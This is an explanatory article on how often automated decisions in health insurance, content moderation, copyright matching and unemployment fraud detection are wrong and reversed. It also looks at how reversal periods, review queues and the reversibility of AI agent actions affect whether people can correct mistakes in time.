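Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Nearly all its members need the insurer's advance approval, called prior authorisation, for some services, such as hospital stays. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research group KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

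Not all of these denials were automated. Insurers use software, including AI, to review some requests, but the federal data do not separate the software's decisions from those of staff. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would make insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using such technology. It also gives an overturn rate of 67% for 2025. This does not show that the rate fell from 80.7%, because the 2025 figure covers only six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers did not have to publish the share of denials that were appealed, so the analysis does not include it.

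In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, whose rulings do not bind the platforms. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, sided with the user in 59% of about 3,000 cases in which it could see the disputed content, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues.

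YouTube's Content ID system is much closer to pure automation. Rights holders such as record labels supply reference recordings, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it applies the action the rights holder chose in advance. In more than 90% of claims, the rights holder takes the video's advertising revenue and leaves the video up. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed about 12.8 million of that year's claims and won 67% of the disputes.

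| Decisions | Volume | Share contested | Share of contested decisions reversed | Reversed as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| YouTube Content ID claims, 2025 | 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67.4% | 0.35% |
| Platform decisions contested under the Digital Services Act, first two years | 165 million contested | Counts contested decisions only | 30% | Needs the total number of decisions |

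A decision can be reversed without anyone finding an error. A Content ID dispute goes first to the company that made the claim, and if the company does not reply within 30 days, the claim expires and the uploader wins. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, cites a small study of 29 disputed claims. The claimants released eight, and the other 21 expired.

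The European dispute bodies also decide many cases by default. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 7,000 decisions without seeing the content. In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content, according to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026). YouTube has said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data.

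User Rights, a German dispute body where Eder and Russo work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84% of concluded cases and in 72% of cases that got a substantive legal review. Health insurers' reversals are also ambiguous because, as KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a required document. The insurer could then have been right to refuse at first and right to approve later.

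### The decisions that nobody contests

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 10% of them, and the insurer overturns 80% of those appealed. If every overturned denial was an error and every upheld one was correct, 8,000 of the appealed denials were errors and 2,000 were correct. Nobody has examined the other 90,000, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if they were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

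In general, when people appeal a share *a* of decisions and reviewers overturn a share *r* of the appeals, the error rate lies between

*a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*).

The width of the range is 1 − *a*, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. Even if half of all patients appealed, the range would be 50 percentage points wide. It is 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage in 2024, and 0.35% to 99.8% for Content ID. A critic who quotes the 80.7% as the insurers' error rate is assuming that unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, while an insurer that quotes the 9% is assuming that no unappealed denial was wrong.

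Even these bounds assume that appeals reach the right answer, and sometimes they don't. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records sent YouTube a removal request, rather than a Content ID claim, saying that it owned the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video and rejected both of Shokin's appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter.

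Re-reviewing a random sample of all denials would narrow the range, but less thorough evidence also helps. A 2022 analysis of one large Medicare Advantage insurer's claims, described by WTOP (2025), covered 5.6 million denials, appealed or not, and traced about 15% of them to coverage rules stricter than traditional Medicare's. Federal rules that apply from 2024 make clear that prior authorisation may not be stricter in this way. By that standard, about 15% of the insurer's denials were wrong, and the true share could be higher, since denials can also be wrong for other reasons.

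Arnórsson and colleagues tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading music whose copyright status they knew and recording how the software responded. It was generally good at recognising music, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because rights holders had supplied incomplete or unverified information. For example, Content ID does not collect copyright expiry dates from them.

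"Nearly half" is a false-alarm rate: the share of uploads that should not be flagged but are. The share of claims that are wrong also depends on how many uploads should be flagged. Suppose 2% of 100,000 uploads with music should not be flagged, and Content ID flags half of those and 80% of the rest. It then makes 1,000 wrong claims and 78,400 right ones, so about 1.3% of its claims are wrong, more than three times the 0.35% that uploaders got reversed. The 2% is only an assumption, and the researchers' choice of music may not resemble ordinary uploads, but the example shows that disputes could easily miss most of the errors.

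### Michigan's fraud findings

The most complete evidence on unappealed decisions comes from Michigan. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by benefit claimants. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the software compared each person's claims with the wages that employers reported every quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. This could make honest claimants appear to have hidden earnings, as Robodebt's averaging later did in Australia.

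MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. If they did not reply within 10 or 14 days, it classified them as having deliberately lied. It also made a finding of fraud if they denied giving false information but chose "I needed the money" as their reason for believing they were entitled to benefits. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It later reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from the period when it made such decisions, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Software alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and the agency reversed 85% of these. In the other 22,589, the software had opened the case and passed it to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. The better-known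 figure of 93% comes from the first 22,427 cases reviewed, of which the agency reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

These figures measure wrong findings of fraud, not wrong findings of overpayment. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Reviewers also overturned every finding based only on a failure to reply, so they may not have established what each person intended in those cases.

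The error rate was about half as high in cases that investigators handled, but that may be because they received a different mix of cases. Staff could also decide a case by following the same decision rules as the software. The division between the two groups is uncertain too. The agency's review counted 64% of the unappealed cases as decided by computer, but the agency estimated elsewhere that only about 14.8% of the period's fraud findings potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication", a term that the parties to the lawsuit used inconsistently. Whichever count is right, a reversal rate of 44% is poor for cases that a person had supposedly investigated.

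MiDAS also shows that appeals can reveal little about the overall error rate. By the agency's count, 4,955 fraud cases from the period were resolved on appeal, about 7% of the total. A state audit found that judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). If every finding the judges did not uphold counts as an error, the appeals alone are consistent with an overall error rate anywhere between about 7% and 99%. The later review put the rate at roughly 70%. People with stronger cases seem to have appealed more often, but most of those who never appealed had also been wrongly accused of fraud.

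The agency finished its review in August 2017, two years after it had switched off automatic decisions and nearly four years after the first ones. Some of those accused also sued the state for compensation. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, with payments due that spring at the latest, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). That was more than ten years after MiDAS made its first fraud findings.

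### Do few appeals mean few errors?

Organisations can reasonably argue that people rarely appeal because most decisions are right. Someone whose video does contain a hit song has little reason to dispute the claim. YouTube's own figures give this argument some support, because uploaders appealed more often where attempted abuse was more common. Any copyright owner can use YouTube's web form to request a video's removal, and attempted abuse is more than ten times as common on the form as on its other copyright tools. Uploaders appealed 9.9% of removals requested through the form, compared with 0.51% of Content ID claims. But they also had more to lose, because a removal request takes down the whole video, while a Content ID claim usually affects only its revenue.

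In Michigan, the argument fails because many people did not know there was anything to appeal. MiDAS posted questionnaires and fraud notices to online accounts. It checked claims up to six years old, so many of the accused no longer received benefits and had no reason to log in. The emails telling them to check their accounts did not mention fraud, and the agency kept sending letters even after earlier ones had come back from the same addresses. People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that they could appeal late if they had a good reason.

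Someone who missed the questionnaire was therefore likely to miss the notice as well. Failing to answer the questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, which stood if the person also didn't respond to the notice. In such a system, the people most likely to have been wronged may be the least likely to appeal.

Some people who did not respond may have known about the finding against them. Patti Jo Cahoo, who faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380, said she did not learn of the finding until months later. The court noted that someone had checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the decision, and that her testimony suggested she may have had some notice. It refused to let the case proceed as a class action, partly because people's experiences differed so much.

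Patients and platform users also face barriers to appealing. A KFF survey found that many people, including Medicare members, do not know how to file an appeal, according to *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a page by the medical billing company Sunknowledge. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports that Appeals Centre Europe has called the EU's dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret". On YouTube, a claimant that rejects an uploader's dispute and then their appeal must file a formal removal request to keep its claim. If the request succeeds, YouTube removes the video and puts a strike on the uploader's channel. An uploader who is in the right may decide that a few dollars of advertising revenue are not worth that risk.

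The trend in Medicare Advantage also counts against the insurers' defence. Between 2019 and 2024 the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the overturn rate stayed above 80% in every year. If the earlier appeals had already included most of the wrong denials, the additional ones should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped. The simplest reading is that people were still not appealing many denials that could have been overturned, although the mix of denials may have changed.

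### What a reversal repairs

Reversing a decision can make up for lost money more easily than for delay. When an insurer overturns a denial of prior authorisation, the patient has already waited for the original decision and the appeal, and KFF warns that such delays may harm patients' health. In a July 2025 poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the past two years. The poll does not show how many had appealed.

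Michigan's reversals often involved no refund. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency said it owed money in only 13% of the cases it had reversed that year, often because it had never collected the penalty. These people mainly benefited from no longer facing a debt and an accusation. The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds for those who had paid. Democrats in the state legislature objected that the refunds left out late-payment penalties and court costs, and said that some families had gone bankrupt, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The 2024 settlement gave plaintiffs more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly claimed from them, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

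Winning an appeal could also take a long time. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who was paid every two weeks for a part-time job and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

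YouTube handles disputed money better. It holds a video's advertising revenue during a Content ID dispute and then pays it to whoever wins, so an uploader who wins doesn't have to reclaim the money from the other side.

A dispute body can have a high overturn rate while little changes for one platform's users, because some reversals never take effect. The EU's dispute bodies cannot bind platforms, so User Rights, one of these bodies, tracks what happens after its cases end. The outcome matched its recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok, but in only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta's platforms got what they had asked for, compared with 69% at TikTok.

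### Whether reversals change the system

Review can reverse individual decisions without changing the system that caused the errors. From 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in a series of Robodebt cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher body decided the question for everyone else. It cancelled or recalculated the debts of the people who had won, but kept raising new ones in the same way until 2019. An agency that wants to keep its system loses little money by accepting a few hundred defeats if hundreds of thousands of other debts go unchallenged.

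Michigan's judges were among the first to warn about MiDAS, and the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. The Detroit Free Press article *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* reported that agency managers repeatedly complained to a senior official in the state's hearing system, who then pressured judges who were too critical. One judge complained of being placed on a "hit list" and barred from fraud cases. The agency also had a financial reason not to change MiDAS, since its penalty and interest fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

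A lawsuit and a federal investigation seem to have achieved more than the appeals the agency lost. Claimants sued state officials in April 2015, and the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions four months later. The US Department of Labor then found that Michigan's practices broke federal law, and the agency agreed to review past findings when it settled the lawsuit in February 2017. The lawsuit and the investigation dealt with the rules that had produced tens of thousands of debts, whereas a judge hearing an appeal could cancel only one.

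Content ID relies mainly on disputes to correct inaccurate claims, but a successful dispute does not necessarily correct the rights holder's entry in the database. If a label still lists a recording whose copyright has expired, the next person to upload it can receive the same claim and have to dispute it too.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal, which may help explain why they overturn more denials than insurers in other programmes without this check. Their original decisions have not obviously improved. They denied 7.4% of requests in 2022 and 7.7% in 2024, and overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials in both years. If missing paperwork explains most of these reversals, insurers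 could prevent many of them by asking for the missing documents before denying a request.

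## How does a reversal period work, and how long must it be?

Michigan finished reversing its wrong fraud findings nearly four years after making the first ones. A reversal period is meant to get mistakes corrected earlier, when correcting them costs less and people can still stop or undo the action. How long the period must be depends on how quickly people notice and correct mistakes.

### Hold, then act, or act, then allow undoing

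Reversal periods come in two designs. In the first, the software delays the action. For example, when it decides that a benefit should end, it sends a notice with the date the payment will stop. If somebody objects before that date, the payment continues while a person examines the case. If nobody objects, the software stops the payment on that date.

In the second design, the software acts at once. It saves a record of the previous state, tells the people concerned what it has changed and gives them a way to reverse it. If somebody asks in time, the organisation reverses the change. Otherwise, it eventually deletes the record or closes the case, and the change becomes permanent. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, a guideline for designers of AI products, recommends telling users about a change and letting them reverse it. It warns that users may not realise they can undo something, or may not know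 which of the system's outputs the undo applies to.

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. At one level in their list, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces, the human has "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At the level below, the computer acts only if the human approves, and at the level above, it acts first and then has to inform the human.

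An unread request for approval blocks the action, but at the other two levels an unread notice lets it stand, so both kinds of reversal period protect people only if somebody reads the notices. Neglect is also harder to spot with a reversal period, because an organisation can carry on as usual after its reviewers stop reading notices, whereas unread approval requests soon leave a pile of unfinished work.

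During a hold, the organisation may keep paying someone who is not entitled to the money. If it acts first, a person who is entitled goes without until somebody restores the payment. HMRC switched from acting first to using a hold when it restarted its Child Benefit checks in March 2026.

American rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, combine the two. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* normally require a state agency to send a notice at least 10 days before it cuts someone's cover. The next step depends on when the person asks for a hearing.

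| When the person asks for a hearing | What normally happens to their cover in the meantime |
|---|---|
| Before the date of the cut | It continues until the hearing decision |
| Up to 10 days after the cut | The agency may reinstate it |
| Later, within a limit of no more than 90 days from the mailing of the notice | It stays cut |

Someone who opens the letter three weeks late can therefore still win the hearing, but may have no insurance while waiting for it. If a person asks for the hearing early and loses, the agency may try to recover the cost of the care it provided in the meantime.

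### The timing condition

A wrong action can be reversed in time only if

time to notice + time in the queue + time to decide + time to restore < reversal period.

Suppose a platform allows 30 days to restore a closed account. The owner notices the closure and complains after 12 days, the complaint waits in a queue for 10, a reviewer decides it in one, and restoring the account takes three. The total is 26 days, which is within the limit. If the wait in the queue grows to 15 days, the total becomes 31 and the account is lost, even though the owner complained as promptly and the reviewer made the right decision.

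An organisation can make the condition easier to meet by putting a decision on hold when someone objects. If people ask for a hearing before the date of a cut, Medicaid postpones the cut until the hearing, however long the queue is. People then only have to notice and object within the notice period.

For some purposes, Medicaid's rules treat a notice as received five days after its date. On that timing, a 10-day notice leaves only about five days to ask for a hearing before benefits are cut. Agencies may shorten the notice to five days if they have facts indicating probable fraud, so the letter might arrive on the day of the cut.

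How quickly people notice a mistake depends on what it looks like. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from its guide to running large computer systems, points out that people quickly notice when a whole database is suddenly empty, while a gradual loss may take days to attract the right person's attention. A study of 19 data recovery efforts at Google found that the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released. A 30-day reversal period could easily have ended before anyone noticed the problem.

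Restoring data also takes time. A full backup of a file system may take hours to make, according to Google, and loading it back probably takes as long. The reversal period also depends on how long the organisation keeps its copies, which the policy may not mention. If a company promises 30 days but deletes its only usable copies after three, the real period is three days. Google has its teams practise restoring data and show that they can do it within a target time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends a tested recovery procedure for agents that modify themselves, because going back to an earlier version may not undo changes to the agent's memory or to the tools it uses.

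### When the queue outgrows the period

The wait for review can grow without limit if automated actions arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose an organisation's software takes 10,000 actions a day, every action goes into a review queue, and each review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours a day, which would require 84 reviewers if each can concentrate for six hours a day.

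The organisation has 20, who can handle 2,400 actions a day between them. The queue grows by 7,600 a day. If the reviewers work in order of arrival, they reach an action that arrived *t* days after the start only once they have dealt with the 10,000 × *t* actions ahead of it, which takes them until day

10,000 × *t* / 2,400 ≈ 4.17 × *t*.

An action that arrives on day *t* waits about 3.17 × *t* days for review, so one that arrives at about day 9.5 waits 30 days. With a 30-day reversal period, the reviewers reach every later action only after its period has closed. They first notice this around day 39, when they get to those cases, and from then on they can't reverse any of the actions they review.

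Extending the reversal period to 90 days only postpones the problem. The first actions to miss the deadline are then those from about day 28, which the reviewers reach around day 118.

The organisation does better if reviewers drop expired cases and review only those they can still change. The table compares the two rules over the first year, when the software takes 3.65 million actions.

| Rule for the reviewers | Actions reviewed in time, 30-day period | Actions reviewed in time, 90-day period |
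|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, including expired cases | About 95,000 (2.6%) | About 284,000 (7.8%) |
| Oldest first, dropping expired cases | 876,000 (24%) | 876,000 (24%) |

With the second rule, the length of the period makes no difference to the share reviewed, which is the reviewers' capacity divided by the number of actions. But reviewers who take the oldest open case will soon review every case just before it expires. If restoring a payment takes two days, their corrections will all be too late. They would have to drop cases at 28 days instead of 30, or start with the newest. Starting with the newest also covers 24% of actions, but reviewers see them within a day, which leaves most of the period for restoring payments.

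Reviewing risky actions first changes which errors get reviewed. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 actions are wrong. A random 24%, or 2,400 actions, would include about 24 of the errors. The 2,400 actions with the highest risk scores might include 70, if the score is good enough. Nobody would review the other 30, and if the score is consistently too low for one type of mistake, the organisation will not find out unless it also reviews some low-risk cases at random.

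The remaining way to keep up is to review faster. Twenty people could review all 10,000 actions on time if they spent 43 seconds on each, but if a proper examination takes three minutes, they would miss errors.

### What it takes to undo an action

Some actions cannot be undone even on the first day. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring exactly the earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever wants to undo the action must already have the authority to restore it without another person stepping in. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change.

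Suppose an AI agent makes a private document public for an hour. The owner knows the old settings and can switch them back, so the first two requirements are met. But if a stranger read the document in that hour, the third is not met, and no backup can help. Many companies keep several live copies of their data, but these may not meet the first requirement. Google warns that a system that keeps such copies in sync will also repeat a mistaken deletion in all of them, probably before anyone can intervene.

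When an action cannot be reversed exactly, a follow-up may still leave things in an acceptable state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls such actions compensable. Sending a correction after a mistaken email is compensation, as is cancelling a ticket for a fee, whereas deleting a file that the agent has just created is exact restoration.

The distinction resembles the "saga pattern" in database design, which dates from 1987. A saga breaks a long operation into steps and pairs each one with another step that compensates for it if something later goes wrong. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, some loss is unavoidable, however well the agent plans afterwards. This follows from their definitions, and it means that organisations can reduce the loss only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example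 by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last.

Most reversals of decisions about people compensate for the harm rather than undo it. Michigan could refund money and cancel penalties, but a refund did not undo a bankruptcy. An organisation that calls a decision reversible may mean only that it can pay the money back.

### Five classes of reversibility

In a paper dated 17 November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi turned these distinctions into five classes of AI agent actions. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

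| Class | What can be recovered | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | 333 | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable state at a known, limited cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Possibly something, but only with a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
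| R4, irreversible | Nothing that would make up for the action | 115 | Never act without permission |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, Waghmare and Sufi put 49 in the restorable and compensable classes and 115, more than half, in the irreversible class. If these labels are right, few of these tools are suited to acting first and letting people undo the action later.

The researchers drafted the labels with the help of AI, and there is good reason to treat them as provisional. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft label, and most of the others were for a higher class. The check was also not independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

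The match of about half also understates the agreement across the whole list, because the sample deliberately included every tool in the two smallest classes, where disagreement was common. Weighting each class by its size would raise the match to about 74%. But the disagreement was concentrated in the class that matters most for reversal periods. The review confirmed only one of the 31 tools labeled restorable in the draft.

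A tool's name is often not enough to decide its class. In another of the paper's experiments, whether closing a browser tab was restorable depended on the browser and the web page. Reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

### Undoing a mistake can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing an action still work after someone else has made a change. In the file test, an agent edited a document and then a colleague edited it too. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work in every trial.

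Two more careful methods protected the colleague's work. One restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and otherwise left it alone for a person to sort out. The other compared the original text, the agent's version and the latest version. If the two edits were in different paragraphs, it removed the agent's and kept the colleague's. If they were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

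In Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, an agent saved a version and a contributor then saved another on top of it. The usual command for undoing the last save removed the contributor's version from the project's history, because it was the most recent, and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file remained on disk.

In the database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, so a check that compared only the original and final states would have reported success even though the new row was lost. A guard that first checked for later changes blocked the deletion and preserved the row.

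These were small, artificial cases in which people made changes one at a time, and the researchers chose them to expose weak points. They show that these failures can happen, but not how often. They also show a drawback of long reversal periods, which give people more time to notice a mistake but also give others more time to build on it. Google had the same problem with old backups. Engineers who restore data from far back usually have to merge it with everything that has happened since, which is much more complicated. Thirty days after a wrong action, the organisation may still be able to undo it, but doing so will take more than one click.

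Developers of AI agents have published little about how they undo an agent's actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, manuals and similar documents about agents. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action's effects, although another 38 described one partially. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some way of rolling back changes in 27 of 435 works. Even fewer covered reversing effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment. Both counts include only published work, and companies may have recovery procedures that they do not describe.

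### When a reversal period is enough and when to ask first

It is reasonable to let software act and correct its mistakes later if people can reverse its actions or cheaply compensate for them, someone is likely to notice a mistake in time, and those affected will not suffer much while they wait. The US Supreme Court considered the last condition in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about whether the government could stop a man's disability payments before giving him a hearing.

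In its opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the court weighed what the person stood to lose, how likely a mistake was and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. It held that a hearing after payments stopped was enough, because disability payments did not depend on financial need, the decisions rested mostly on medical reports, and a person who won would get all the missed payments. George Eldridge had also been able to see the agency's reasons and reply in writing before his payments stopped.

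Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before the government stopped welfare payments. The difference was that a wrong decision could deprive someone on welfare of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Repaying the money later could not make up for that. The court admitted that the difference between welfare recipients and disabled workers could be overstated, since disabled workers could hardly find temporary jobs and waited more than a year after the cut for a decision following a hearing.

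A separate American law applies when federal agencies use computer matching, which compares records to find people who may not be entitled to a benefit, much as HMRC did with flight data. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* explains that an agency must verify the information before it cuts or refuses a benefit, and must give the person a chance to contest it. The law has exceptions, but a similar rule in Britain would have made it hard for HMRC to suspend payments first and check payroll records later. Social Security Administration staff guidance (1997) adds that the verification must be independent, so repeating the match would presumably not be enough.

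Irreversible actions need a different approach, though a hold before they take effect can still help. If an email waits in an outbox for an hour, the sender can stop it without needing a saved copy or anyone's cooperation. But if nobody looks during that hour, the email is sent and can't be undone. Serious actions of this kind should require a person's approval, because a lack of objection is too weak a form of consent. Shi and DiFranzo similarly say that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it deserves beforehand. They add that approval must be requested before the consequential step, since approving a payment after it has gone out is too late.

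The amount of review work depends on which actions an organisation classes as irreversible. Anthropic estimated in its February 2026 study of agents that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. In the queue example that would be 80 actions a day, which one reviewer could examine in four hours. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 21% of tools irreversible, but that is a share of tools rather than actions, and agents may use a few harmless tools most of the time.

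A stricter rule produces far more requests. Waghmare and Sufi took recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, mostly simulated customer service, and counted how often the agent would have had to ask permission if approval were required for the three least reversible classes of action and for any action that could send data to outsiders after the agent had read data. The agents would have made 1,904 requests in 8,761 actions, or about 22%. At that rate, the 20 reviewers in the example would spend about nine-tenths of their time on approvals. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. All the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rate for current agents may differ.

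*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that approving every action is already a strain, and cites Microsoft's view that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Reversibility is one way to choose those actions, but it should not be the only one. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. A delay does not always make things safer either. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer for a day protects its customer if the transfer is fraudulent, but if it was the deposit on a house, the customer may lose the house. In a moving car, correcting the system can itself be dangerous, as Microsoft observes, and there is no useful reversal period.

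## Are wrong actions noticed before the reversal period ends?

Reversal periods range from 30 minutes on American stock exchanges to 90 days in Medicaid, and longer ones do not necessarily work better. It also matters who is watching, what prompts them to look and how often they object in time.

### Stock trades: 30 minutes to object

When an exchange's software matches a buyer with a seller, the trade normally stands. US exchanges make an exception for "clearly erroneous" trades, which contain an obvious error in a term such as the price or the number of shares. The *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* give a member firm 30 minutes from the trade to request a review. The request must include the details of the trade and the reason for thinking it wrong. An officer of the exchange generally decides within another 30 minutes, and at the latest by the start of the next day's main session.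 The firms affected then have 30 minutes to appeal to a panel, and a firm that loses its appeal pays $500. The *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, another US exchange, sets similar deadlines but allows up to 60 minutes to request a review of trades that arrived through a different exchange.

These deadlines are realistic because the losing party can see the loss at once. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 shares at $55 while they are selling for $50 on other exchanges. It overpays by $50,000, and its own systems can show this within seconds. The seller has no reason to complain, but the buyer can request a review without the seller's agreement.

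The officer's task is also fairly simple, because the rules define an error mostly by price and nobody has to establish what the trader intended. Before the main session, for example, a trade in a stock worth more than $50 generally counts as clearly erroneous if its price was at least 6% worse than a reference price, usually the last sale price.

A longer period would also cause problems. Traders often open or close other positions automatically after a trade. If the exchange cancels the trade, they are left with positions that no longer make sense, as the lawyer Gary DeWaal explains in Katten's *Bloomberg Speaks With Gary DeWaal on NYSE Glitch Implications* (2023). The longer the exchange waits, the more of these positions traders are likely to have taken. NYSE does let its officers accept some requests for up to 60 minutes before the main session, chiefly when the price was off by more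 than three times the usual threshold.

In 2022 NYSE proposed to make its rule permanent and to limit when firms can get a review, according to a notice published by Justia (2022). Under the amended rule, trades in the main session qualify for review only in a few situations, such as when a trade happens before the market's automatic price limits are available. Those limits normally pause trading in a stock whose price moves too far, too fast.

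### The NYSE opening of 24 January 2023

That situation arose a few months later, on 24 January 2023. NYSE normally opens each listed stock with an auction that sets its first price of the day, but that morning its software skipped the auction for 2,824 of the 3,421 securities listed there. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026).

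The evening before, NYSE staff had switched on a backup trading system for maintenance. When they tried to shut it down, they sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. At about 11 pm an automated check of the backup failed. Staff assumed that unfinished maintenance was the only cause and marked the check as resolved, without fully investigating it or asking a supervisor. They later discovered that the backup was still running, and shut it down at 1:48 am. By then it had sent quotes with a price of zero, which led the main system to treat the auctions as already done.

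Trading began at 9:30, and 84 of the securities almost immediately went into automatic pauses because their first prices were so far from prices in the rest of the market. NYSE staff checked only whether prices had stayed at the limits long enough to trigger the pauses. They had, so at 9:48 the exchange announced "STATUS: NORMAL". An SEC official contacted the exchange two minutes later, and NYSE blamed a client's quotes. Its staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09 and told members about a problem at 10:21.

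A firm that traded at 9:30 had until 10:00 to request a review. Waiting for NYSE to announce a problem would have made the request 21 minutes late, though a firm watching its own losses could have noticed the problem without the announcement.

NYSE did not depend on these requests, because its officers can also review trades on their own initiative. They have 30 minutes from when they detect the error or, in extraordinary circumstances, until the next day's main session. According to an exchange statement carried by Markets Media, NYSE cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities on its own initiative, most of them the same day. The cancellations therefore do not show how many losing firms objected in time. If the officers' 30 minutes had started with the trade, they would have run out for the earliest trades before staff understood what had happened.

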